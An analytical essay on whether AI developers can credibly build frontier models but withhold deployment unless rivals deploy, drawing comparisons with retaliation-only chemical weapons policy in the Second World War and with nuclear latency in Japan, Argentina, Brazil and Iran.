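# Building Advanced AI and Holding It Back Unless Rivals Deploy

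## What it means to hold an AI capability in reserve

In a reserve posture, a company or state builds an advanced AI capability, announces that it exists, and promises not to deploy it unless a stated event occurs, usually a rival's deployment of something comparable. There are similar cases in arms control. States have kept chemical weapons for retaliation only, and some have stopped just short of building nuclear weapons they knew how to build.

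Suppose a company has trained a model well ahead of its competitors' models. The model can, for example, find flaws in widely used software or do much of an AI researcher's job. The company announces the model, publishes some test results, and says it won't sell the model unless another developer sells an equivalent. It hopes to avoid the harm of an early release without giving up its lead. Its competitors then have to decide whether to believe the announcement and whether to slow down or speed up.

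Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside both were debating, on safety grounds, whether to keep future models for internal use only. The imaginary company faces a different problem because its decision also depends on whether rivals deploy.

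### Models, weights and degrees of use

A "frontier model" is, loosely, one of the most capable AI models in existence. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) defines it relative to other models, as one that comes close to or exceeds the average capabilities of the most capable existing models and differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. California's 2025 law SB 53, which the archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead covers models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

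The number is outdated. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A post on the forum LessWrong called this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying computing power (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A promise about rivals needs the relative definition anyway, because it concerns who is ahead of whom.

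The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build such a model in stages. In pre-training, they feed it enormous amounts of data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the result, for example by rewarding good answers. Both stages adjust the model's weights, which are numbers that set the strengths of the connections inside it. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, without paying the hundreds of millions of dollars it now costs to develop a leading system from scratch.

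Deployment means putting the model to use, in one of three degrees. In internal use, the developer uses an unreleased model itself, for example in research or coding. Restricted access gives the model to selected outside organisations for stated purposes. External release offers it to the public or to paying customers. Most released models stay on the developer's computers and customers send requests to them, so the developer can still cut off access. Alaga and Schuett point out that a developer can't do this if it publishes the model's weights.

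Developers normally use a new model internally before any public release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this period usually lasts weeks or months, and that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

Under California's SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, not counting access for outside evaluators. Internal use falls under separate duties. For example, large developers must send a state office a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, by default every three months. A company could therefore promise never to deploy a model, in this sense, and still run thousands of copies on its own research. If the model is good at AI research, this may be the use the company's rivals fear most.

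### The parts of the promise

A reserve posture has five parts: what the holder keeps back, what it discloses, what it commits not to do, which event ends the restraint (the trigger), and who decides that the event has occurred.

A company could hold back a particular set of weights. That is easy to define, but the company could get round the restriction by training and selling a slightly different model. It could instead hold back any model above a certain level of ability, which someone would then have to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model compresses text. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with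 the same loss could therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

A developer could disclose only that its model exists, but rivals would have little reason to take that seriously. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* sorts the useful information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Evidence of capabilities shows rivals that the model is worth worrying about, while evidence of usage helps them judge whether the developer is keeping its promise to hold the model back. A developer could easily publish plenty of evidence about capabilities and almost none about usage.

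The prohibition can cover only external release, extend to restricted access and internal use, or apply to a single purpose. Anthropic said in November 2026 that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use the model for research on making future AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the pledge in full and thinks it hopelessly short. Other uses of the model may start on the first day. The hold ends after 14 days whatever rivals do, so it is a waiting period rather than a reserve posture. A promise that covers only release allows much more, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "[k]eeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

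The trigger is probably the hardest part to write down. "Comparable" requires a way to measure ability, which is difficult, and "deploys" requires a threshold for how much use counts. Anyone can see an external release, but a holder that waits for one may lose its lead to a rival that uses its best model only internally. If internal use also counts, the holder can free itself from the commitment at any moment by citing intelligence about the rival that nobody else can check, so the commitment binds it very little.

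The fifth part therefore matters more than it first seems. If the holder decides for itself whether a rival has crossed the line, its promise is only as reliable as its judgment of the competition. A government or an outside examiner could decide instead. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing AI development, Karpf (2026) raised the broader objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and observing that Amodei's company was winning the race.

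### Arrangements that look similar

A pause in training stops the capability from coming into existence. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resuming only if the talks fail and China's leadership seems set on racing. Like a reserve posture, this plan makes the developer's next step depend on a rival. But a developer that pauses before training its next model has no such model for a thief to copy or its own staff to use secretly. If it resumed, it would need time to catch up with a rival that hadn't stopped. Amodei rejects pausing as "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A reserve posture may appeal to people who agree with him, because it lets training continue.

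In a staged release, the developer widens access to a model step by step, from a few testers to the public. The developer expects to release the model and uses what it learns at each step to decide when. A developer that holds a model in reserve may never release it.

Holding a capability in reserve includes disclosing it, which a secret stockpile does not. A rival that doesn't know about a capability can't be reassured by a promise to withhold it or deterred by the prospect of its use. But announcing a capability also shows rivals that it can be built, and secrecy avoids this.

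If-then commitments are the arrangement most similar to a reserve and the easiest to confuse with one. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, describes them as commitments that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. Its example is a model able to guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only where determined users would reliably fail to extract that help, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting deployment in the policies of about a dozen companies.

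In an if-then commitment, a danger triggers the restriction and working safeguards lift it. A rival's progress should not matter, since a competitor's release does not make a dangerous model safer. In a reserve posture, the restriction lasts until a rival deploys, however many safety problems the holder has solved.

In practice, a company's promise to hold back a capability because it is dangerous can also depend on what rivals do. The Carnegie primer suggests that early voluntary commitments include an "escape clause" that lets a company stop adhering if an actor outside the commitments is close to building more capable models. Several companies' pledges have moved in this direction. The primer argues for the clause on the grounds that rules binding only careful companies could give careless ones the lead. The argument against it is that it lifts the restriction during a close race, when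 a company is most tempted to cut corners.

### When keeping the promise pays

Whether a holder keeps its word depends partly on what it could gain by cheating. Inspection games are a family of models for this kind of problem, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to inspect. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces them to Dresher in 1962 and Kuhn in 1963, who had Cold War arms agreements in mind.

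The simplest version needs three quantities. Let *g* be what the holder gains from covert use of the model, *q* the probability that others detect it, and *c* the cost to the holder of their answer, whether that is a fine, lost contracts or a rival's own deployment. Keeping the promise earns zero. Breaking it earns *g* for certain and costs *c* with probability *q*, so the expected result is *g* − *qc*. The holder does at least as well by complying when that is zero or less, which gives the condition

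*q* ≥ *g*/*c*.

With *g* = 3 and *c* = 10, the chance of detection must be at least 0.3 to deter cheating. At 0.2, cheating yields 3 − 2 = 1 on average, so the holder cheats. At 0.5, it yields 3 − 5 = −2, so the holder complies. A harsher response can make up for weaker detection. If *c* rises to 30, a 0.1 chance of detection is enough.

This assumes that a holder who gets caught keeps what it gained. That seems about right for AI, because nobody can undo the research a model has already done. If detection eliminated the gain, the threshold would fall to *g*/(*g* + *c*), which is 3/13, or about 0.23.

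Real inspectors make mistakes. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) distinguishes false alarms, where the inspector accuses someone who obeyed the rule, from violations that raise no alarm. Missed violations lower *q*. If inspectors examine half of all occasions and miss two in five of the violations there, then *q* is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the holder in the example is exactly at the threshold for complying. False alarms weaken the incentive to comply. If an honest holder faces a false accusation with probability *a*, and the same penalty, it complies only when *q* − *a* ≥ *g*/*c*. With *a* at 0.1, detection has to reach 0.4. A false alarm can have a worse effect when the holder is keeping a model in reserve, because a rival that wrongly concludes the holder has cheated may deploy its own model, and that deployment is the holder's trigger to deploy.

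The formula also treats cheating as a single act. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends Dresher's game to repeated violations with different rewards. In its example, a violator diverts nuclear material a little at a time and gets the largest reward once there is enough for a bomb. Covert use of a model for AI research could similarly bring months of small gains and then a much stronger successor.

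The condition covers only one holder and one source of punishment. A third developer that made no promises can train an equivalent system and set off the trigger even if the original pair keep theirs. The penalty *c* also depends on someone being willing to impose it. A customer who relies on the holder's products, or a government that wants its national champion to win, may detect a violation and do nothing.

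Monitoring alone can't deter cheating if the gain is large enough. If *g* is 12 and *c* is 10, the required probability of detection is 1.2, so cheating would be worthwhile even under perfect monitoring. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers an extreme case between states, in which the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage from AI and wants to convince adversaries that it won't trample them. It judges a credible commitment challenging, though perhaps feasible, when adversaries are very confident both that the advantage is coming and that the United States would want to use it. The prospects are better when they are unsure. A company faces a similar problem, because the more impressive the model it announces, the larger *g* looks to everyone else.

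### Four tests

The arithmetic covers only part of what a reserve posture must do. Four tests apply to every capability held in reserve, whether a nerve agent or a language model.

The promise is credible if others believe both that the holder will keep the capability back until the trigger and that it will deploy the capability once the trigger comes. The compliance condition addresses only the restraint. Evidence for one belief can undercut the other. If a company describes its model as too dangerous to sell, its restraint becomes plausible, but it is harder to believe that the company would release the same model because a competitor had done something reckless.

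A capability leaks when it, or the knowledge needed to build it, reaches someone other than the holder. IAPS's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* calls unreleased systems ahead of the public frontier a prime target for theft, and says the industry's current security is probably insufficient. A capability can also leak without theft of the weights, through distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one, so even a small programme of restricted access could produce enough outputs for distillation.

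A promise to hold a capability in reserve is verifiable if outsiders can establish that the holder is keeping it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed embedded evaluators, outside examiners with access close to an employee's, as the key to verifying commitments to slow down. Such access can conflict with the need to prevent leakage. The evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and could publish its main conclusions. However, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers. Readers outside the company therefore had to trust METR on much of the assessment.

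The last test is the effect on the race. A rival that believes the promise may feel less pressure to rush out a product. But it has also learned that the capability is achievable and that it is behind, which are both reasons to spend more. This is the hardest of the four tests to settle, because nobody can observe how fast rivals would have moved if the holder had released the model or never mentioned it.

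## Chemical weapons kept for retaliation only

For much of the twentieth century, major powers kept stocks of poison gas and promised not to use it first. This is the closest precedent in form to a reserve posture. Each power built the weapon, its rivals generally knew it had one, and it was to use the weapon only if an enemy did so first. States largely kept the promise in Europe during the Second World War but broke it in several other wars. They eventually replaced it with a ban on having the weapons at all.

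### A ban on use that left stockpiles legal

The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 prohibits the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, points out that it did not restrict their development, production or stockpiling. Its parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves", which made the Protocol a contract. It did not protect colonies, insurgent groups or countries that had never joined, and if one party broke it, the victim could retaliate with the same weapons.

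Many governments spelled this out in a reservation, a statement limiting what a state accepts when it joins a treaty. Under the usual wording, a state "shall cease to be bound by the Protocol vis-à-vis any State" whose forces, or whose allies' forces, fail to comply. If a country with this reservation is at war with two allied states and one of them uses gas, the country may use gas against both. ProCon's *Geneva Protocol 1925* lists Britain and the Soviet Union among the states with such a reservation. The wording does not specify who establishes whether a violation has occurred, so each state judged for itself. The United Nations did not set up a mechanism for investigating allegations until 1987.

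The negotiators had considered going further than a ban on use. In 1920 military advisers to the League of Nations argued that limits on peacetime production would not prevent the use of gas in war. At the 1925 conference the United States proposed banning exports, but delegates objected that this would leave countries without a chemical industry vulnerable to those that had one. A ban on use, by contrast, applied to all countries equally.

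The United States then did not ratify the Protocol for fifty years. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* blames the army's Chemical Warfare Service, which lobbied against ratification with help from Congress, chemists and veterans' groups. During the war, therefore, America's promise rested on its president's public statements.

### Wartime threats and stocks

When war began in 1939, Britain and Germany exchanged pledges not to use gas first, according to Legro (1994) in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*. In May 1942 Churchill extended the British threat, saying he would treat a gas attack on the Soviet Union as an attack on Britain and retaliate against German cities. The next month Roosevelt gave Japan a similar warning against using gas in China.

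On 8 June 1943 Roosevelt made the policy general. He ruled out first use and promised "full and swift retaliation in kind" for a gas attack on any of the Allies, in a declaration quoted in Moon's *Pressing at the Limits*. Berlin radio denied that the Axis planned to use gas and described such threats as an alibi for using banned weapons, according to *No Gas Warfare* (1943), a report in New Zealand's Grey River Argus. In February 1944 the pope's envoy in Washington passed on Japan's promise not to use gas provided the United States did not, which appears in the US Office of the Historian's *Assurance by the Japanese Government that it would not use poison gas* (1944).

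The historian Richard Overy describes the preparations behind the threats in his 2024 EuropeNow review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book *Holding Their Breath*. In 1943 and 1944 the Royal Air Force enlarged its stock of gas bombs and listed German cities to attack if Germany used gas first. But the Allies worried that an enemy who learned of their stocks might expect a gas attack and strike first. American preparations were less advanced. Moon found that they still fell short of requirements in summer 1944, a year after Roosevelt had promised swift retaliation.

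The promise of restraint was not completely reliable either. Churchill considered using gas against a German landing in England in 1940, which would have been first use. British and American planners discussed it again for the invasion of France, and in 1945 for the war against Japan. Overy thinks the Allies might have used gas if they had believed it necessary.

The Allies found it harder to decide whether an enemy had used gas than to threaten retaliation. In a 1942 message published by the Office of the Historian, the Chinese government told Washington that Japan had used mustard gas at Ichang the previous October, and that Chinese and foreign doctors had certified the cases. Roosevelt called the reports of Japanese gas use authoritative, but the Allies never retaliated. Legro writes that the British army preferred to ignore the evidence because retaliation might bring gas attacks on India,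 which was poorly defended against them. In 1944, when India was no longer at risk, the British chiefs of staff still would not accept the evidence. Overy is more sympathetic and writes that the Allies had no firm evidence at the time. Churchill's promise to Stalin had also alarmed the chiefs, because Britain had no way to check a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas.

In September 1944 a small Jewish group, the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, asked the American military chiefs to threaten Germany with gas unless it stopped murdering Jews in gas chambers. The chiefs replied that the proposal was outside their remit. Their advisers had argued that the threat would not stop the killing and that carrying it out would start an unrestricted gas war. Moon argues that the chiefs refused because the pledge protected members of a military coalition, in which the Jews of occupied Europe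 had no status.

In both cases, the holder considered the drawbacks of retaliating when it decided whether its trigger had been met. An AI developer that decides for itself whether its trigger has been met could likewise overlook a rival's deployment that it didn't want to respond to.

### Germany's secret nerve agents

German chemists had developed nerve agents, a newer and deadlier class of chemical weapon that the Allies lacked. By the end of the war, Germany held about 7,000 tons of munitions filled with the nerve agent tabun.

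Otto Ambros, a senior chemist at IG Farben, described a meeting with Hitler on 15 May 1943 in testimony reproduced in the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*. Hitler accepted that countries with plenty of petroleum could make more mustard gas than Germany, but believed that only Germany had tabun. Ambros answered, "I have justified reasons to assume that Tabun, too, is known abroad." He added that if Germany used its special gases, other countries would soon copy them and produce far more.

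The first claim was wrong. HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?* describes research by Frank Dinan, a chemistry professor, who found that the Allies knew nothing of tabun and could not have retaliated with it. Ambros had told Hitler that publications and patents had already revealed the nerve agents, but Dinan found no mention of tabun in the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and says the patent was secret. He suspects that Ambros misled Hitler on purpose.

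Ambros's story may not be reliable, because he told it as a defendant and had a strong reason to present himself as a restraining influence. The tribunal did give him some credit for helping to dissuade the leadership from using gas.

If his account is right, Germany was deterred partly by a capability the Allies didn't have. Its own tabun didn't deter the Allies, because Germany had kept it secret. Ambros's second argument was that using the weapon would reveal it, and a rival with more industrial capacity could then overtake Germany. That argument didn't depend on any mistake about what the Allies knew. An AI developer with a small lead might reason the same way about releasing a model that competitors could study and copy.

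### Why neither side started a gas war in Europe

Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, describe a near-consensus among historians on three reasons chemical weapons were not used: each side threatened to retaliate, governments abhorred the weapons, and armed forces were not ready to use them. Historians disagree about how much each mattered.

Japan's conduct is good evidence that fear of retaliation restrained the use of chemical weapons. According to a book passage reproduced in Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), Hirohito approved the use of gas in southern China in July 1940. A year later, as Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, the army chief of staff explicitly prohibited it. The passage attributes the change to concern that Western powers could retaliate in kind, and the opponent was the most obvious difference between the two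 cases.

But fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation. Overy notes that fear of reprisals did not stop either side from bombing cities. Price and Tannenwald add that armies refrained from using gas in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, where they faced no threat of retaliation in kind. They argue that decades of legal and moral condemnation had set gas apart from other weapons, and that without this stigma it might have become ordinary military equipment.

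Others put more weight on military unreadiness. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, notes that Germany had not put many of its latest agents into usable munitions when war began. Raw material shortages and early victories without gas then gave it less reason to catch up. According to Ambros, German stocks of most types in 1943 were less than half what the General Staff wanted. Price and Tannenwald reply that unreadiness itself needs explaining, and that the stigma against gas helps to explain it.

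Legro's earlier article gives a different reason for the neglect, that gas did not suit the way either country's forces liked to fight. British army officers disliked it after the First World War, and the air force did not want to give up bomb loads it trusted. German commanders relied on fast movement, which gas would have slowed. As evidence, he cites incidents that either side could have treated as a reason to use gas. Polish defenders killed German soldiers with mustard gas in 1939, and the German command assumed that Poland's leaders had not ordered it. In 1941 German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks and judged the evidence insufficient, even though twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds.

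Deterrence alone does not easily explain these incidents, since an army that wanted to use gas had several excuses to begin. Fear of retaliation most plausibly worked because the generals expected to gain little from gas (*g* was small in the compliance condition). This seriously weakens the comparison with AI, where *g* may be very large.

*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* analyses a 1944 survey of American soldiers in Hawaii. In the survey, 67% supported using gas against Japan only in retaliation, which was Roosevelt's policy, and another 24% supported using it first.

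### Where the arrangement failed

The worst violations were against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan secretly manufactured it from 1929 and used it extensively in China, according to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*. The Tokyo war crimes trials held nobody legally responsible. Iraq inflicted 50,000 chemical casualties on Iran in the 1980s, according to Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen*. Iran began its own chemical weapons programme in 1983 in response to Iraqi attacks, but there is no firm evidence that it ever retaliated with gas.

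Fear of retaliation is one explanation for this pattern. Price and Tannenwald offer another, that governments found gas less objectionable in wars with countries they did not consider "civilized". Italy argued that Ethiopia did not deserve to be counted as civilized. The two explanations are hard to separate because the countries Europeans considered uncivilized usually lacked chemical weapons too. Either way, a promise that depended on the enemy's ability to retaliate did little to protect weaker states.

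The stocks were also dangerous to their owners. On 2 December 1943 German aircraft bombed Bari, an Italian port that supplied the Allied campaign, and hit the American ship *John Harvey*, which was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in case Germany started a gas war. The gas spread through the harbour, where many sailors were in the water, and drifted over the town. In total, the raid killed about 1,000 military personnel and merchant seamen and about 1,000 civilians. Legro attributes many of the deaths to contaminated water and air, but Allied censors allowed medical reports to describe gas injuries only in general terms, so it is difficult to determine exactly how many people died from gas rather than bombing.

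The Allies tried to conceal the disaster. When they no longer could, their military chiefs prepared a statement repeating that they would not use gas unless the enemy did first, and calling the accident "a calculated risk". The risk was hard to avoid, because retaliating swiftly meant keeping gas near the fighting. Accidents there could be mistaken for attacks. At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied depot and a cloud of gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander quickly told his German counterpart that the release was unintentional, and his counterpart believed him.

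### From conditional non-use to abolition

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits possession as well as use. Each party promises "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, and Zanders explains that this duty continues whatever other states do, even if an enemy violates the treaty. Most states have withdrawn the Geneva Protocol reservations that preserved their right to retaliate with gas, because that right would contradict the newer treaties.

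The change came first for biological weapons, which a separate convention banned in 1972. When the United States finally ratified the Protocol in 1975, it reserved the right to retaliate with chemical agents only.

The Iran–Iraq war helped to discredit the older arrangement for chemical weapons. BNB Legal's *Geneva Protocol 1925* describes an international conference held in Paris in January 1989 in response to the extensive use of gas in that war and the growing number of states able to make it. Conditional non-use did nothing to stop that growth. If the main protection against gas is the ability to retaliate with it, every state that fears an attack has a reason to build a stock. Smaller countries had made a similar point in 1925, saying they would need to make their own gas if the great powers kept theirs.

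A ban on possession also lets inspectors look for prohibited stocks in peacetime, before any attack, although they may miss them. The Protocol allowed stockpiles, so a violation could be detected only after someone had used the weapon, and even then governments could dispute or ignore the evidence.

Abolition was easier for countries with other ways to defend themselves. The American Legion (2013) notes that the United States has other ways to accomplish its missions, but doubts that this explains the taboo. Several Arab states opposed the convention, objecting that they would lose a deterrent while Israel kept its undeclared nuclear weapons. Destroying the stocks was slow even for a willing government. Sagan (2000) gave 2007 as the deadline for the United States to destroy its chemical weapons, but the country did not finish until 2023.

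## States that could build nuclear weapons and have not

The chemical stockpiles of the last century were finished weapons, but many states have acquired the means to build nuclear weapons without building any. Scholars call this ability nuclear latency. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries developed it to some degree, and only ten of them went on to make weapons.

A latent state can still make threats. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked. He said that whether it had to start making a bomb "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* opens its account of such threats with this speech (Fuhrmann, 2024). As in a reserve posture, Kukoč promised restraint and named the event that would end it.

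### Measuring latency

The hardest step in making a bomb is obtaining the fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually with gas centrifuges, to a few per cent for power reactors or about 90% for weapons. Reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both kinds of plant have civilian uses, so owning one doesn't prove that a government wants a bomb.

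Older measures of latency relied on general signs of industrial ability, such as steel production and numbers of chemists. One such index gave Colombia and Peru the highest possible score for 2001, although neither could make fissile material. Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach instead counted enrichment and reprocessing plants. They searched public records on all 69 countries that had built a research reactor, and required two independent sources for each plant. They found 241 plants, and the version now online, Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, lists 253. Some are probably missing, since 21 of the 31 latent countries built at least one plant in secret. The simplest version of the measure also counts a small laboratory the same as an industrial plant, so Fuhrmann's later work separates partial latency from full latency, the ability to produce enough material for at least one bomb.

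The other common measure is breakout time. Published figures are hard to compare because some cover only the time to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, while others cover the time to a working weapon. A country with no enrichment plants would need far longer. Fuhrmann reports that only seven of eighteen countries that pursued centrifuge enrichment succeeded, and they took fifteen years on average to reach a large-scale plant.

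### Japan

Japan has about 44 tonnes of plutonium from its power reactors, according to WION's *China Sounds Nuclear Alarm Over Japan’s 44-Tonne Plutonium Stockpile* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, assumes a first bomb needs 8 kilograms, so the stock would be enough for about 5,500 bombs. Most of the plutonium is in Britain and France, which reprocessed the fuel, and IAEA inspectors monitor the portion held in Japan.

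In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Japan could make at least a crude device within a year. Fuhrmann mentions other estimates ranging from less than six months to two years.

Japan has not officially set any condition under which it would build nuclear weapons. Its three non-nuclear principles, which date from 1967, are a pledge not to produce, possess or host them. Any threat to build nuclear weapons is mostly implicit, though SMA's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of a talk by Fuhrmann, describes Japan as signalling that it could start production soon after a North Korean missile landed on its soil. Such a threat would be hard to believe over a minor incident, such as the brief entry of Russian military planes into Japanese airspace in 2006.

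The principles are government policy, so a government can revise them. In July, the defence minister called for a more open debate about nuclear weapons while the government was considering a revision (Johnson, *Japan 'cannot avoid' nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*, 2026). In an April poll, 75% wanted to keep the principles and 21% wanted to revise them. The prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in August that Japan "maintains" them but would not say whether new strategy documents would affirm them (nuclear-news, *Takaichi, the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, and a Strained US Nuclear Umbrella*, 2026). The more immediate question is whether to let American nuclear-capable forces into Japan.

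It is hard to tell how much Japan's ability to build nuclear weapons has contributed to its safety, because the United States has also promised to defend it. Weakening that promise would make it less certain that Japan would continue to forgo nuclear weapons, even if nothing changed at its nuclear plants.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil were rivals, and their military governments both worked on uranium enrichment, partly in secret. Both stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In May 1982, during the Falklands War, White House staff warned that a humiliating defeat for Argentina would lead both countries to seek nuclear arsenals. The next year Argentina announced that it had enriched uranium at a pilot plant.

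Neither Argentina nor Brazil built a bomb. Their civilian presidents visited each other's enrichment plants in the late 1980s, and in 1991 the two governments created a joint inspection agency, ABACC. Each country's inspectors check the other's facilities, alongside the IAEA. Both countries joined the NPT later in the decade.

Brazil still enriches uranium, and its former rival Argentina helps check how it uses this capability through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). AI developers holding models in reserve would need similar checks by their rivals. Those inspections could expose secret designs, a problem Brazil faced in 2004 when it screened its centrifuges from IAEA inspectors. ABACC's success may not carry over to a fierce race, because Argentina and Brazil had already begun to trust each other when they created it, and neither expected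 to gain much from cheating.

### Does latency deter or provoke?

Fuhrmann describes three ways latency might deter an attack. A state can threaten to build a bomb, threaten to build one and then use it, or leave its enemies unsure whether it already has one. The first threat is the easiest to believe, but it works only if enemies also believe the state will stay unarmed when they leave it alone.

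Fuhrmann and Tkach used their dataset to test whether nuclear latency protects countries. For each pair of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000, they checked whether one had started a militarised dispute with the other. A dispute was nearly 40% less likely when the potential target had nuclear latency, with other factors held at their averages. They described the evidence as preliminary and did not claim to have shown cause and effect.

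In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark analyzed statistics on a variety of military and bargaining outcomes and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They also expected that after the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran's latency would do the country more harm than good.

Countries don't acquire enrichment plants at random, which complicates both studies. A government that expects an attack has more reason to build a plant, which can make latency look dangerous. Wealthy countries with powerful allies, such as the Netherlands, also build plants and would rarely face attack anyway, which can make latency look protective.

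Fuhrmann now criticises both studies, including his own, for not identifying the conditions under which latency deters. In his book *Influence without Arms* (2024), he tries to get closer to cause and effect. Its chapter *Reaping Rewards* examines how the onset of latency affects fatal disputes, crises, other countries' foreign policy preferences and deployments of American troops, and the book adds twenty case studies. Overall, according to the publisher's summary, he finds that latency strengthens deterrence and influence but also triggers conflict and arms races.

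In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) expects nuclear latency to help a state that can make fissile material, has a great deal at stake and shows restraint, for example by complying with the NPT and doing no work on explosives for a bomb. He names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as particularly well placed. A state racing towards a bomb is more likely to provoke an attack. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered preventive attacks on an enemy's nuclear plants.

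In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) studied how states use the threat of building a bomb to extract concessions. He found a "sweet spot" between too little and too much latency. A state far from a bomb can't make the threat believable. A state very close to one easily can, but it struggles to convince others that it will stop if they give it what it wants.

Fuhrmann and Volpe disagree about states that are close to building a bomb. Fuhrmann predicts that getting closer generally brings more influence, and thinks treaties and visible restraint can reassure others. Volpe thinks that once a state has produced fissile material, signaling restraint convincingly requires too great a sacrifice. A developer with a finished model is in the equivalent position, which Volpe considers the worst for reassuring others.

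### Iran

Iran halted a secret weapons programme in 2003 but kept improving its ability to enrich uranium. The 2015 deal limited enrichment to 3.67% and the enriched uranium stockpile to 300 kilograms, both for fifteen years, with extensive inspections. The Obama administration estimated that the limits lengthened breakout time, the time needed to make enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. The extra time was meant to let other governments notice a breach and respond.

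The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. Iran began enriching uranium to 20% and then 60% in 2021, probably hoping that openly moving closer to being able to build a bomb would bring the United States back to an agreement, according to an article in War on the Rocks. By June 2025 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade material for one bomb within a week, though its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had probably not decided to build one, according to *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran*, by the think tank CSIS. Building a working weapon would have taken longer than producing the material.

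*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026), by former US counterproliferation official Eric Brewer, gives the most detailed account of how Iran used this position. Brewer thinks the position helped Iran at first. In the months after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, groups backed by Iran attacked American forces more than 170 times, and the early American response was limited. Washington also twice declined to have the IAEA's board censure Iran, partly because it feared Iran would expand its programme in response. In January 2024 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said of the country's nuclear abilities, "I think we have achieved such deterrence."

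In April 2024 Iran and Israel attacked each other directly, and Iranian officials began openly threatening to build a bomb, but they named different triggers. One official named any attack on Iranian soil, another named a threat to the country's existence, and a general named attacks on nuclear sites or even threats against them. Israel hit air defences near a nuclear site that month and missile factories in October. By early 2025 Israel had crossed several of these lines and Iran still hadn't built a bomb, so Israel may have concluded that it wouldn't. Each time a holder doesn't act on a vague trigger, its next warning becomes less believable.

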